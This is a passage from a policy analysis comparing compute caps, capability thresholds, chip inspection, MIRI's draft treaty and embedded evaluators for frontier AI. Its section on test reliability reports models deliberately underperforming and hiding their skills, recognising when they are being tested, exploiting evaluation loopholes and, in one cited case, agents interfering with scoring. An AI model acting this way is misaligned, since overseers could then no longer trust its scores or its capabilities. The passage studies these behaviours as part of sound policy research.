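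A cap also leaves officials less discretion. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown based on compute would apply equally to all frontier companies, so a government could not use it to punish one it disliked. Under Amodei's plan, regulators would judge models one at a time, which leaves more room for favouritism. Parekh reports that Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions.

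Governments also have more influence over compute than over ideas. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that frontier AI's dependence on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain gives any effort to restrain it significant leverage. It also cautions that governments may not be able to achieve restraint in practice, especially internationally.

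However, a fixed cap would slow progress without stopping it. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, and that better algorithms make each FLOP three times as productive every year. The effective compute behind the best models would then grow twelvefold a year, or tenfold about every 11 months. If a cap held the largest runs at their present size, algorithms would keep improving, but a tenfold increase would take about 25 months, so progress by this measure would be a little under half as fast.

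That might give safety researchers useful time. To freeze ability altogether, the cap would have to fall by a factor of three every year, and companies could no longer repeat training runs that had been legal a year earlier.

### How quickly a threshold decays

The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. In 2024 it estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3.

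The estimate is based on how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It therefore leaves out most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning, and it is only indirect evidence about dangerous skills such as carrying out cyberattacks.

California's law begins to apply at 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how much compute another developer would later need to match a model that needs that amount today.

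| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time until it drops below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | almost 4 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 15 months |

At the threefold rate, a developer that matched the model after one year would use well under the Californian compute threshold but still exceed the European one. Soon after the second year, it would be under both. At the sixfold rate, it would need only about a quarter of the European threshold after two years.

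Sixfold is slightly above the top of Epoch's range, but plausible. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found the pace of Anthropic's capability gains had almost doubled over the past year, mainly because the company was using its own AI. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from more chips. Only better methods make a compute threshold less effective over time.

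Decay also weakens the complaint that 10^25 is out of date. The EU chose that number about three years ago, and it is now small compared with the largest runs. But at the threefold rate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today is roughly as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP was then. Someone who wants the law to cover only the leading companies should raise the threshold, and someone who worries about a particular ability should lower it.

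Which of these matters more depends on the danger. The leading companies reach each new ability first, and governments can use the following year or two to prepare before smaller developers catch up. That may be enough time for cyberattacks, because defenders can use it to fix their software. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a model that could help someone make one would still be dangerous in 2028, even if larger companies had better models by then.

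Legislators could write the decay into law by dividing the threshold by three each year. If the true rate were sixfold, the threshold would be four times too high after two years. If it were 1.8-fold, the threshold would be nearly three times too low. A trigger can tolerate errors of this size, especially alongside revenue and spending tests. With a cap, the same errors would permit models it was meant to prevent or shut down harmless research.

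### When more compute does not mean a better model

Epoch's analysis of GPT-5 illustrates the problem with compute caps. In 2025 it estimated that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, a less capable model released about six months earlier. The estimate rests on indirect evidence because OpenAI doesn't publish its figures. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI could get more improvement for its money from reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training than from a larger pre-training run.

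A compute cap set between the two models would have banned the weaker one and allowed the stronger. Epoch expected OpenAI's later models to use more compute again, so this does not show that compute has stopped mattering. But a stronger model can use less compute than a weaker one for a whole generation of models, which is about as long as a regulator might take to revise the cap.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) already warned that nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, relied heavily on the belief that larger pre-training runs are the main source of progress. Legislators can correct part of the problem by counting all training compute, as the EU and California do. Doing so matters much more now than when Heim and Koessler wrote. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.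 A law that counted only pre-training would have missed roughly half of that model's training compute.

Compute used after training is harder to correct for. Models that reason step by step do better when they have more time to work. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the ARC Prize Foundation's test of abstract reasoning, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The training compute was the same in both cases, so no training threshold could reflect the difference.

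A cap on the size of a run would also leave most research unaffected. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, mostly on research and development, and that only a minority of the research spending went to the final training runs of released models. The rest of that research spending went to experiments and unreleased models. Developers use experiments to find better algorithms, so a company barred from larger runs could use its chips to find algorithms that make the cap obsolete by getting the same capability from smaller runs.

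### Limiting how companies divide their compute

The AI Futures Project proposes a different kind of limit, under which a frontier company would have to devote at least 70% of its compute to serving outside customers. At least another 25% would go to safety research, and the company would have to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. This would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause.

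Regulators find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, and much work is both. The publication requirement is a clever response, because a company that spent its safety allocation on capabilities would supply all the compute and then have to share the results with its competitors. AI Futures Project would start the safety share at about 5%, low enough for the rule to do little harm even if all of that compute went to capabilities, and raise it once the arrangement was working.

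The rule covers experiments and reinforcement learning as well as large runs, so a company could not avoid it by moving chips between them. Better algorithms would still let the company do more with the remaining 5%, so the government would track the models' abilities and adjust the compute percentages accordingly.

It has weaknesses, some of which the group points out. A company might pay a customer to generate training data, so the rule would have to forbid it to buy such data or to train on customers' conversations. Constant percentages would also gain most of the extra time while models were still relatively weak, but the group wants progress to be slowest later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and better AI could help with safety research. Finally, auditors would have to see what the chips were doing, because counting them would not show whether the company had kept to its 5%.

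The same group also suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. This limit needs neither a FLOP count nor a capability test. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is similar, but it is much shorter and applies only to significantly more capable models. A model's age is easy to define and hard to disguise, but auditors would still have to establish which model did a particular piece of research.

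### Amodei's argument for blocking models

In September Amodei considered two ways to slow frontier AI development, according to Parekh. Regulators could limit the compute that companies spend on capabilities research, or they could block models that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. By November he preferred the second, because it rewards companies for making models safer instead of only slowing the companies down.

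Amodei argues that a compute cap gives a company no commercial reward for spending on safeguards, because a company with excellent safeguards faces the same limit as a careless one. Under his rule, better safeguards would let a company proceed sooner. Companies would then compete partly on safety, which is the aim of his "race to the top".

A compute cap can discourage safer algorithms. AI Futures Project imagines companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a company that did so would get only as much capability as a competitor could get from 10^26 FLOP with the more efficient algorithm. The cap would push every company towards the most efficient method available, whether or not anyone understood it. A rule about capability and safeguards would let companies use as much compute as the safer method needed.

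Amodei names CAISI, the AI safety body at America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, as the agency to set the thresholds. According to Hot Air, the agency could block models that were too capable for their safeguards even if they posed no imminent danger. Parekh calls the result close to a licence to train and the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

The companies are already familiar with capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Every policy METR had studied for its original 2024 report used capability thresholds. Amodei's law would in effect give an outside agency control over a practice that companies had adopted voluntarily.

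That change matters because companies wrote the existing policies for themselves. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic prepared one framework to comply with California's law alongside the policy it really follows, and he doubts that a legislator could write requirements for risk reports that a determined company couldn't easily game. He worries that Amodei has not explained how the tests would constrain companies, though he does not accuse any company of cheating on a particular test.

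Parekh, who writes for investors, points out that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas capability thresholds would not. Anthropic depends on buying more compute, so it has a commercial interest in avoiding a cap. This is a reason to examine Amodei's preference carefully, but it does not weaken the argument about incentives.

A more serious difficulty is that his rule requires two measurements, while a cap requires one. The agency would have to determine how capable a model was and how good its safeguards were, then decide whether they matched, with no common unit for comparing them. The AI Futures Project's proposal to limit each company's estimated risk has the same problem. The group admits that its method depends on competent assessors, that companies would pressure them, and that a malicious government could abuse the method more easily than a compute rule.

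OpenAI's limits of 30 November also leave out compute and are based mainly on perplexity. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company considers perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress on it, despite the commercial sensitivity. OpenAI also says that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, so its first condition, that people can still monitor them, may be difficult to meet.

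### How reliable are the capability tests

All this assumes that testers can find out what a model can do, and some evidence from 2026 casts doubt on that. In February the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large international group of experts, warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. That month Anthropic reported that an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had run preliminary tests on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work, because the model so often remarked that it was probably being tested.

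Alignment tests measure how a model tends to behave, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than usual. Tests of ability are less vulnerable to this, because recognising a test does not enable a model to solve a problem that is too hard for it, though a model can still fail deliberately.

Apollo had shown this in an experiment published in December 2024. It gave models multiplication problems and documents describing the consequences of their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved nearly every problem when the documents gave it a reason to do well, but only about a third when they warned that the developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored above 50%. A capability threshold that blocks a model similarly gives both the model and its developer a reason to prefer a low score.

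The AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably detect this. They could train the model further on those tasks, which tends to bring out concealed skills, and use automated auditors to search the company's research for signs that the company had trained the model to underperform. Both methods require access to the model's internals and the company's records, so testers who can only send questions to a finished model could not use them.

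Models can also interfere with the scoring, as Amodei says OpenAI's agents tried to do during the July attack on Hugging Face. If a model succeeded, the score could be too high or too low, and a regulator could not tell which from the score alone.

Good models also outgrow the tests. Anthropic reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's cybersecurity evaluations, so they could no longer measure further improvement. METR had a similar problem when it estimated the longest software tasks that the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its first confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, and it explained that the model had nearly exhausted METR's tasks. That sixteenfold range is larger than the error that two years of decay would probably introduce into a compute threshold.

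If a model answers every question on a test correctly, testers know that it has passed the level the test measures, but not how far beyond it the model is. This matters less for a low threshold than for a high one, because a regulator can act on knowing that the model has passed the lower level. Amodei and OpenAI both want a series of rising thresholds, so somebody would have to write harder tests before each new generation of models arrived. Hassabis's quarterly updates are an attempt to do this, and his testing body would need the money for it.

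Perplexity is probably more robust to deliberate underperformance, because there is no list of questions to answer and underperforming would be more complicated than giving a wrong answer. But a perplexity score cannot show whether a model could plan a biological attack. A regulator would therefore need perplexity to track general progress and separate tests for particular dangers, and only those tests would be vulnerable to a model that hides what it can do.

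### What would settle the matter

Some of the disagreement is empirical, and regulators could reduce it within a year or two.

A first step could be to collect each frontier model's total training compute, with reinforcement learning counted separately, and its results on a common set of tests. If models trained with similar compute had similar abilities, a cap on compute would be a reasonable substitute for a limit on capability. If their abilities differed widely, as GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 suggest they might, compute would be useful only for choosing which models to examine. The same records would show how quickly compute thresholds become outdated, replacing an estimate based on models that are now at least three years old.

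Developers could also state, before each large run, the scores they expected the model to reach, and an agency could compare these forecasts with the results. If the forecasts were usually accurate, the agency could decide whether to allow a run before it began, based on the run's planned compute and method. If they were often wrong, there would be a stronger case for Amodei's approach of testing during training, with the power to stop a run.

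Measuring the reliability of the tests needs a separate experiment. One team could train a model to hide a harmless skill, such as playing an obscure game, and another team could look for it without knowing what it was. Repeating this with many models would give an error rate for capability tests, a figure no regulator has at present. The testers should search both with and without access to the company's records, because Amodei's embedded evaluators would have that access and Hassabis's testers would not.

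If testers found nearly all the hidden skills, Amodei's rule would be better than a compute cap, since it rewards safety and doesn't depend on a number that goes out of date. If they missed many, the argument for some limit on compute would be much stronger, even though the limit would be crude. The law could require in advance that, when an agency can no longer establish whether a company's models have passed a threshold, the company must keep its next training run at the size of its last one until the tests improve. Because this cap would be temporary, it would have little time to go out of date, and the company would have a reason to help write better tests.

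## Inspection of chips, models or companies

Any limit on AI development, whether on compute or capability, depends on someone outside the company being able to check that the company complies. An inspector could examine chips and data centres, the models themselves, or a company's practices, meaning how its staff train, test, protect and use the models. Hassabis's testers would examine models. Amodei's embedded evaluators would examine both models and practices, and the agency that OpenAI's leaders described in 2023 would inspect "systems". None of these plans includes sending inspectors into data centres to find out what the chips are doing.

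Tests can show what a model can do, but only after the company hands it over. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify. Nobody can yet read a model's inner workings well enough to prove anything to an outsider. An inspector must also check that the company uses the same model it submitted. The company could supply a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if anyone alters a single parameter. However, an inspector cannot use hashes to find models that nobody has disclosed.

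Inspectors might learn of a hidden model from a company's staff, documents or internal logs, depending on how much the company lets them see and whom they may talk to. Chips provide a different kind of evidence, because a large training run occupies thousands of them for weeks whether or not the company declares it.

### The size of a 10^26 FLOP run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Assume that each chip is rated at 10^15 FLOP per second and reaches 35% of that speed in training. The number of chips is the total compute divided by the time, the speed and the utilisation:

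10^26 ÷ (7.8 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 37,000 chips

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, is rated at almost exactly this speed. It draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the servers, networking and cooling. The run would therefore need about 50 megawatts, roughly what 40,000 American homes use on average.

An electricity company would notice a new customer of that size, but an existing data centre could already use far more power. Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, and the run would need only about a twentieth of that. An inspector could visit such a site, find every chip the owner had declared, and leave without knowing whether a twentieth of them were training a forbidden model. If the owner used the whole site for the run, with equally efficient chips, it would finish in under five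 days, so a monthly visit could miss it.

The run would need fewer chips on newer hardware. The superchips in the European plan for a CERN for AI are about five times as fast as an H100, so about 7,300 would be enough. They would draw about 17 megawatts, based on that plan's power budget. A developer could also split the work among several sites, with some loss of efficiency.

Finding out what the chips at a site have done takes several steps beyond counting them, and they get harder as they go.

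### Following the chips

An inspectorate would begin by setting up an international register of advanced chips, since none exists. Each chip would be entered when it left the factory, and its owners would report whenever they sold, moved or scrapped it. This needs no new technology, and it would be easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Chips already sold would be harder to register. Nvidia alone has sold millions, and 37,000 missing chips would be a small discrepancy in a register of that size.

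The next step is to check that the chips are at their registered locations. An inspector's server can send a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into it and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres from the server. The owner cannot fake a shorter distance without extracting the key from the chip. Nvidia developed optional location software of this general kind in late 2025, so the method exists for owners who cooperate. A smuggler can keep the chips offline, although a chip that stops replying gives inspectors a reason to investigate. Location checks also cannot detect a developer who rents computing capacity in another country, because the chips there would be where their owner said they were. The board's brief mentions this workaround.

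Inspectors could then visit the data centre, compare the chips' serial numbers with the register, and look at the networking, which determines how many chips can work on one model. Visits work today if the owner and the government agree. To find an undeclared site, inspectors would need intelligence from satellite images, electricity records and informants.

Power readings can narrow down what the chips are doing between visits. In a large pre-training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. When chips answer customers' questions, their power use follows demand over the working day. Ordinary meters already record power use, but the owner controls them. The board describes meters that would detect tampering and report remotely, along with similar monitors for the traffic between chips. Engineers could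 add these to existing data centres, but they would show only energy use and communication, not the calculation. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from customer use, because the model spends much of its training time generating answers, as it does for customers.

The last step is to get evidence of what a cluster calculated. In one approach, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, together with the code and data. Inspectors pick an interval at random, repeat that part of the training on chips they trust, and check whether the result matches the next copy. If the developer saved 1,000 copies and the inspectors repeated ten intervals, the check would add about 1% to the compute. Academic researchers have tried versions of this on small language models. A frontier run would be much harder to check, because chips produce slightly different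 results each time and the developer would have to hand over its most valuable secrets or somehow shield them.

The main obstacle would be making each check reliable when the owner controls the building, the software and the records, rather than carrying out enough checks. If a hidden run occupied a twentieth of a site's chips for 90 days, and inspectors could reliably establish what a chip was doing, about 59 checks of random chips at random moments in that period would give a 95% chance of catching the run at least once.

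Some recent chips have a feature called confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it. This lets a developer and an evaluator run code they have both read without either learning anything about the other's data except the result. The board says that confidential computing can already support some forms of verification but is unlikely to withstand every government's attempts to break it. Its brief also discusses neutral data centres that rival parties would build and guard together, and future chips that could prove what they had calculated. Some experts think that two years and tens of millions of dollars would bring these future chips to production at scale, while others think they are impossible. Even if the optimists are right, replacing enough of the world's existing chips would take several more years.

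A simpler system could start sooner. The board describes one, which it considers technically feasible, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the company renting out the chips checks the notification before granting access. However, the largest developers increasingly own their data centres or, like Google DeepMind, belong to a company that does. Someone else would then have to do the checking, because the supplier and the customer are the same company.

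### How far nuclear safeguards carry over

The comparison with the IAEA works best for chips. Like uranium, advanced chips are physical, countable and hard to make, and a register of them would resemble the records of nuclear material that states keep for the agency's inspectors.

The comparison between compute and plutonium fails because compute is used up. Plutonium that a state diverted last year still exists, and inspectors can detect its absence by weighing what is left. Computation leaves no such material behind. An enrichment plant is a better comparison, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if they run for longer, material for a bomb. Inspectors there measure the enrichment of what comes out and take dust samples, which can reveal a few particles of bomb-grade uranium. But a training run produces a file, which an engineer can copy to another country and delete from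 the machines.

Secrecy is also a greater problem for AI inspections than for nuclear ones. A state can let the IAEA measure its fuel without revealing how to build a reactor, but a record of what a frontier cluster calculated could reveal to a competitor how to build the model. An AI agency would therefore need either inspectors whom every party trusted or methods, still being researched, that prove compliance without revealing the calculations.

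### A treaty written out in full

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, has drafted articles, with commentary, for the kind of agreement that the three executives only allude to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Further training of a model that existed when the treaty took effect would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

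The cap is a tenth of the European trigger and a hundredth of the Californian one. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would forbid training such a model again, although people could keep using the existing one. They set the cap low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. To stop developers from getting around the cap by calculating with shorter, less precise numbers, the treaty would count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

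A low cap makes cheating harder to detect. On the earlier example's assumptions, a 10^24 FLOP run over 90 days needs only about 370 chips and half a megawatt, which no satellite would pick out and an electricity company might overlook. The draft would therefore limit the chips themselves, barring anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at 35% of its rated speed, would take almost six years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

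A cheat could combine many small clusters. Twenty-three of them, bought for about $12 million at 2025 prices, would be fast enough to complete the forbidden run in 90 days if their owner could train one model across all of them. The draft prohibits this by counting chips as one cluster if they work together or if the connection between machines is faster than 25 gigabits per second. The connection limit slows conventional training, but developers are getting better at training across distant sites. If clusters with slower connections worked together, inspectors could enforce the rule only if they found out.

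The coalition would first have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues would find them through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence agencies, power monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They reject registering only new chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, since each superpower would assume the other was hiding chips.

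Inspectors at the monitored sites would determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would have continuing physical access to the chips, which the paper describes as probably necessary. Built-in verification would later reduce the number of inspections. Approved runs could use only training methods on an official list, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

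That ban on research is the most controversial part of the draft. It is included because compute thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the hidden 16-chip cluster that needs almost six years to train a model today could train an equally capable one in under eight months after two years of progress. The paper predicts that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and argues that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. It proposes instead to restrict the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the skills to improve the algorithms, and to check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

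The draft answers all five questions of the yardstick. It measures training compute and chips, and it gives the work to a technical body alongside the two superpowers' own agencies. Inspectors have access to the monitored facilities. Member states impose the consequences, which begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. The Executive Council is probably the weakest part. It starts with only the United States and China as members, and it approves short-notice inspections. Its active decisions need consensus, so each country seems able to block an inspection of its own sites, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can veto a sanction against itself. The other country would then have to rely on its own spies.

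The paper also acknowledges other problems. It argues that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that better algorithms or a different way of building AI could undermine it. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance could come with little warning. Models that improve by thinking for longer when they are used already weaken a rule that concentrates on training. Because existing chips would survive, a country that openly broke out of the treaty could move fast, and the paper says it is hard to predict how well the measures would prevent secret projects. It accepts that inspections might leak sensitive information and that a government could abuse the powers, but argues that an unregulated race would be worse in that respect. It also says that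 the political will does not exist yet, and proposes a staged version that starts with measures to build confidence.

Even someone who rejects MIRI's view of the danger can learn from the draft what enforcing such a strict compute cap requires: inspectors in every sizeable data centre, a search for chips in private hands, and eventually controls on research. A higher cap, such as 10^27 FLOP, would require much less of this for the first few years, because a developer would need about 370,000 H100s to exceed it in 90 days. It would also allow much more capable models.

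### What the leaders' plans would open to inspection

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, they asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's Pachocki. Much of that capacity would have to be for verification, because no government will slow its own companies for long without evidence about what other countries' companies are doing.

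IFP's own recommendations cover verification in more detail than that summary of the letter. IFP wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and develop joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together. The request is modest but well timed, because if verification takes two years to develop even on the optimists' estimate, a government that waits until it wants an agreement will have no way to check compliance.

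The table compares what an outsider could examine under each plan.

| Plan | Chips and data centres | Models | Company practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, May 2023 | Tracking of compute and energy, with nobody named to do it | Inspection and safety tests | Audits and security levels |
| Altman's forum, July 2026 | Nothing | Analysis of abilities and dangers | Periodic audits and certification |
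| Hassabis's standards body, July 2026 | Nothing | Tests before release | Encouragement to vet staff and protect systems |
| Amodei, September to November 2026 | Location checks on exported chips | Compulsory tests, including before internal use | Embedded evaluators |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Register, 16-chip limit and on-site inspectors | Approval and monitoring of medium-sized runs | Interviews and whistleblowers |

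OpenAI's remark in 2023 that tracking compute and energy "could go a long way" is the closest any of the three companies' leaders has come to proposing inspections based on compute. The remark names those two quantities and nothing else. A law based on it would have to specify whether electricity companies must report large customers, how large those customers must be, and who could enter a building after a suspicious reading. A reporting threshold of 20 megawatts would catch the example run on H100s but could miss the same run on newer superchips.

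The leading developers do not hide their data centres, however, and for them the question is what happens inside.

Hassabis's plan includes no way to learn about a training run while it is under way, since his testers see a model only when the company is ready to release it. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators stop a training run, and they would learn about the run mainly from the company's own risk assessments and from evaluators working in its offices, rather than by inspecting chips. This avoids nearly all the unsolved technical problems described above, because an evaluator can read a company's training plans and talk to the engineers instead of inferring what they did from a power meter. But it works only where the company welcomes the evaluators or a law forces it to admit them. It would miss a developer that falls outside the law, or one that trains a model at a site the evaluators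 don't know about.

### The banking precedent

Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent. In the United States, these are government examiners who work full-time on the largest banks, often on the premises, and read confidential internal records. The law gives them that access, and a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. If they find a serious weakness, their agency can order the bank to fix it.

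METR, the non-profit evaluator to which Anthropic has given the most access, has no such powers and works there at the company's invitation. It can publish what it finds, which bank examiners usually can't. Examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, and the public often learns about a problem only when the bank fails, but a regulator can act on what the reports contain. Anthropic's arrangement relies on publicity because no regulator has the authority to act on METR's findings.

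After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Evaluators with full access to an AI company could fail in the same way.

### What the evaluators have been allowed to see

According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, Amodei promised in September to let evaluators enter offices, use internal systems, read risk assessments and publish their findings independently, subject to limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. One reason he gave was that the company's own reports, though hundreds of pages long, are not enough. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

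Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the negotiations that followed, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch them at work and barring an evaluator embedded in one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such a bar would make evaluation harder, because few people have the necessary skills and an evaluator who knows several companies can compare them. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications.

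On 15 October Anthropic announced its arrangement with the outside evaluator METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch.

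Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but may publish without Anthropic's permission. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, which makes their work closer to consultancy than to inspection. The biosecurity group SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

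METR's first results, published three weeks later, show how useful this access is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic let this disagreement on an important point stand. The review came almost four months after mid-July, however, which is longer than the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed. Evaluators would have to work much faster if the regulator were to rely on them during that period.

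A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the arrangement. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR disclosed the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore see that an independent group reviewed the evidence, but they cannot check its reasoning. Anthropic's explanation is credible, since competitors would want to copy a method that accelerates AI research. For the same reason, companies will often be most reluctant to disclose the most important evidence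 about self-improvement.

The size of the team is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of examined procedures, while six evaluators would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He thinks Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the pilot the best news he had seen all week.

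OpenAI has promised similar access but has provided less of it in public. It told Reuters that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports, only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions. Its edits to an earlier report suggest that it may go further. Before an outside investigation into the July attack on Hugging Face was published, OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters. The researchers said their main conclusions had survived.

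Mowshowitz thinks the commitment by the two companies "has not entirely survived contact with reality". He blames the expense and annoyance of protecting intellectual property from people who are supposed to see everything, and doesn't accuse the companies of bad faith. No law sets the terms. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leading American companies signed in September, calls for independent evaluation but doesn't explain how to do it. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independence, broad access and protection from retaliation by the companies.

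Evaluators on these terms could already do much of a compute inspector's work. An evaluator can estimate a training run's FLOP from the model's architecture and the amount of data, since a standard language model needs about six operations per parameter for each token it trains on. METR probably can't use that method, because its access excludes architecture. Calculating the total from the chips, as in the 10^26 FLOP example, requires only the records of which job ran on which chips. Anthropic names compute as an example of information too sensitive to publish, and says it gives evaluators deep access for that reason. METR could therefore compare those records with the electricity bill and announce whether a run had stayed below an agreed limit, without publishing its size.

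## What would make a company comply

Whether developers obey an oversight body depends on what they stand to lose. An evaluator such as METR could announce that Anthropic had broken an agreed limit on training, but the company would face no legal penalty. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei variously propose to block a developer's models by law, shut it out of the American market, deny it access to advanced models, or rely on the damage to its reputation. None of them proposes to cut off an American developer's supply of chips.

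### What a developer could lose

Amodei would give the government the most power. Under his November outline, a federal agency could bar a company from releasing a model, using it internally or training it further. A company that defied the agency would face court proceedings. Congress has not passed such a law. Compute would play no part in the penalty, but it would help determine which companies the law covered if the law kept the threshold in Anthropic's June framework.

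Hassabis would rely at first on the prestige of being tested, and later on shutting models that fail the tests out of the American market. No American statute provides for that, but the European Union already has a comparable power. Under the AI Act, the Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

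Losing access to a market matters much to a company only if the market is large. Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate safety rules for every frontier company that wanted to operate there, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has not yet published a draft law or said which companies it would cover. A developer that disliked the rules could leave Australia at fairly little cost, but few could afford to leave the United States.

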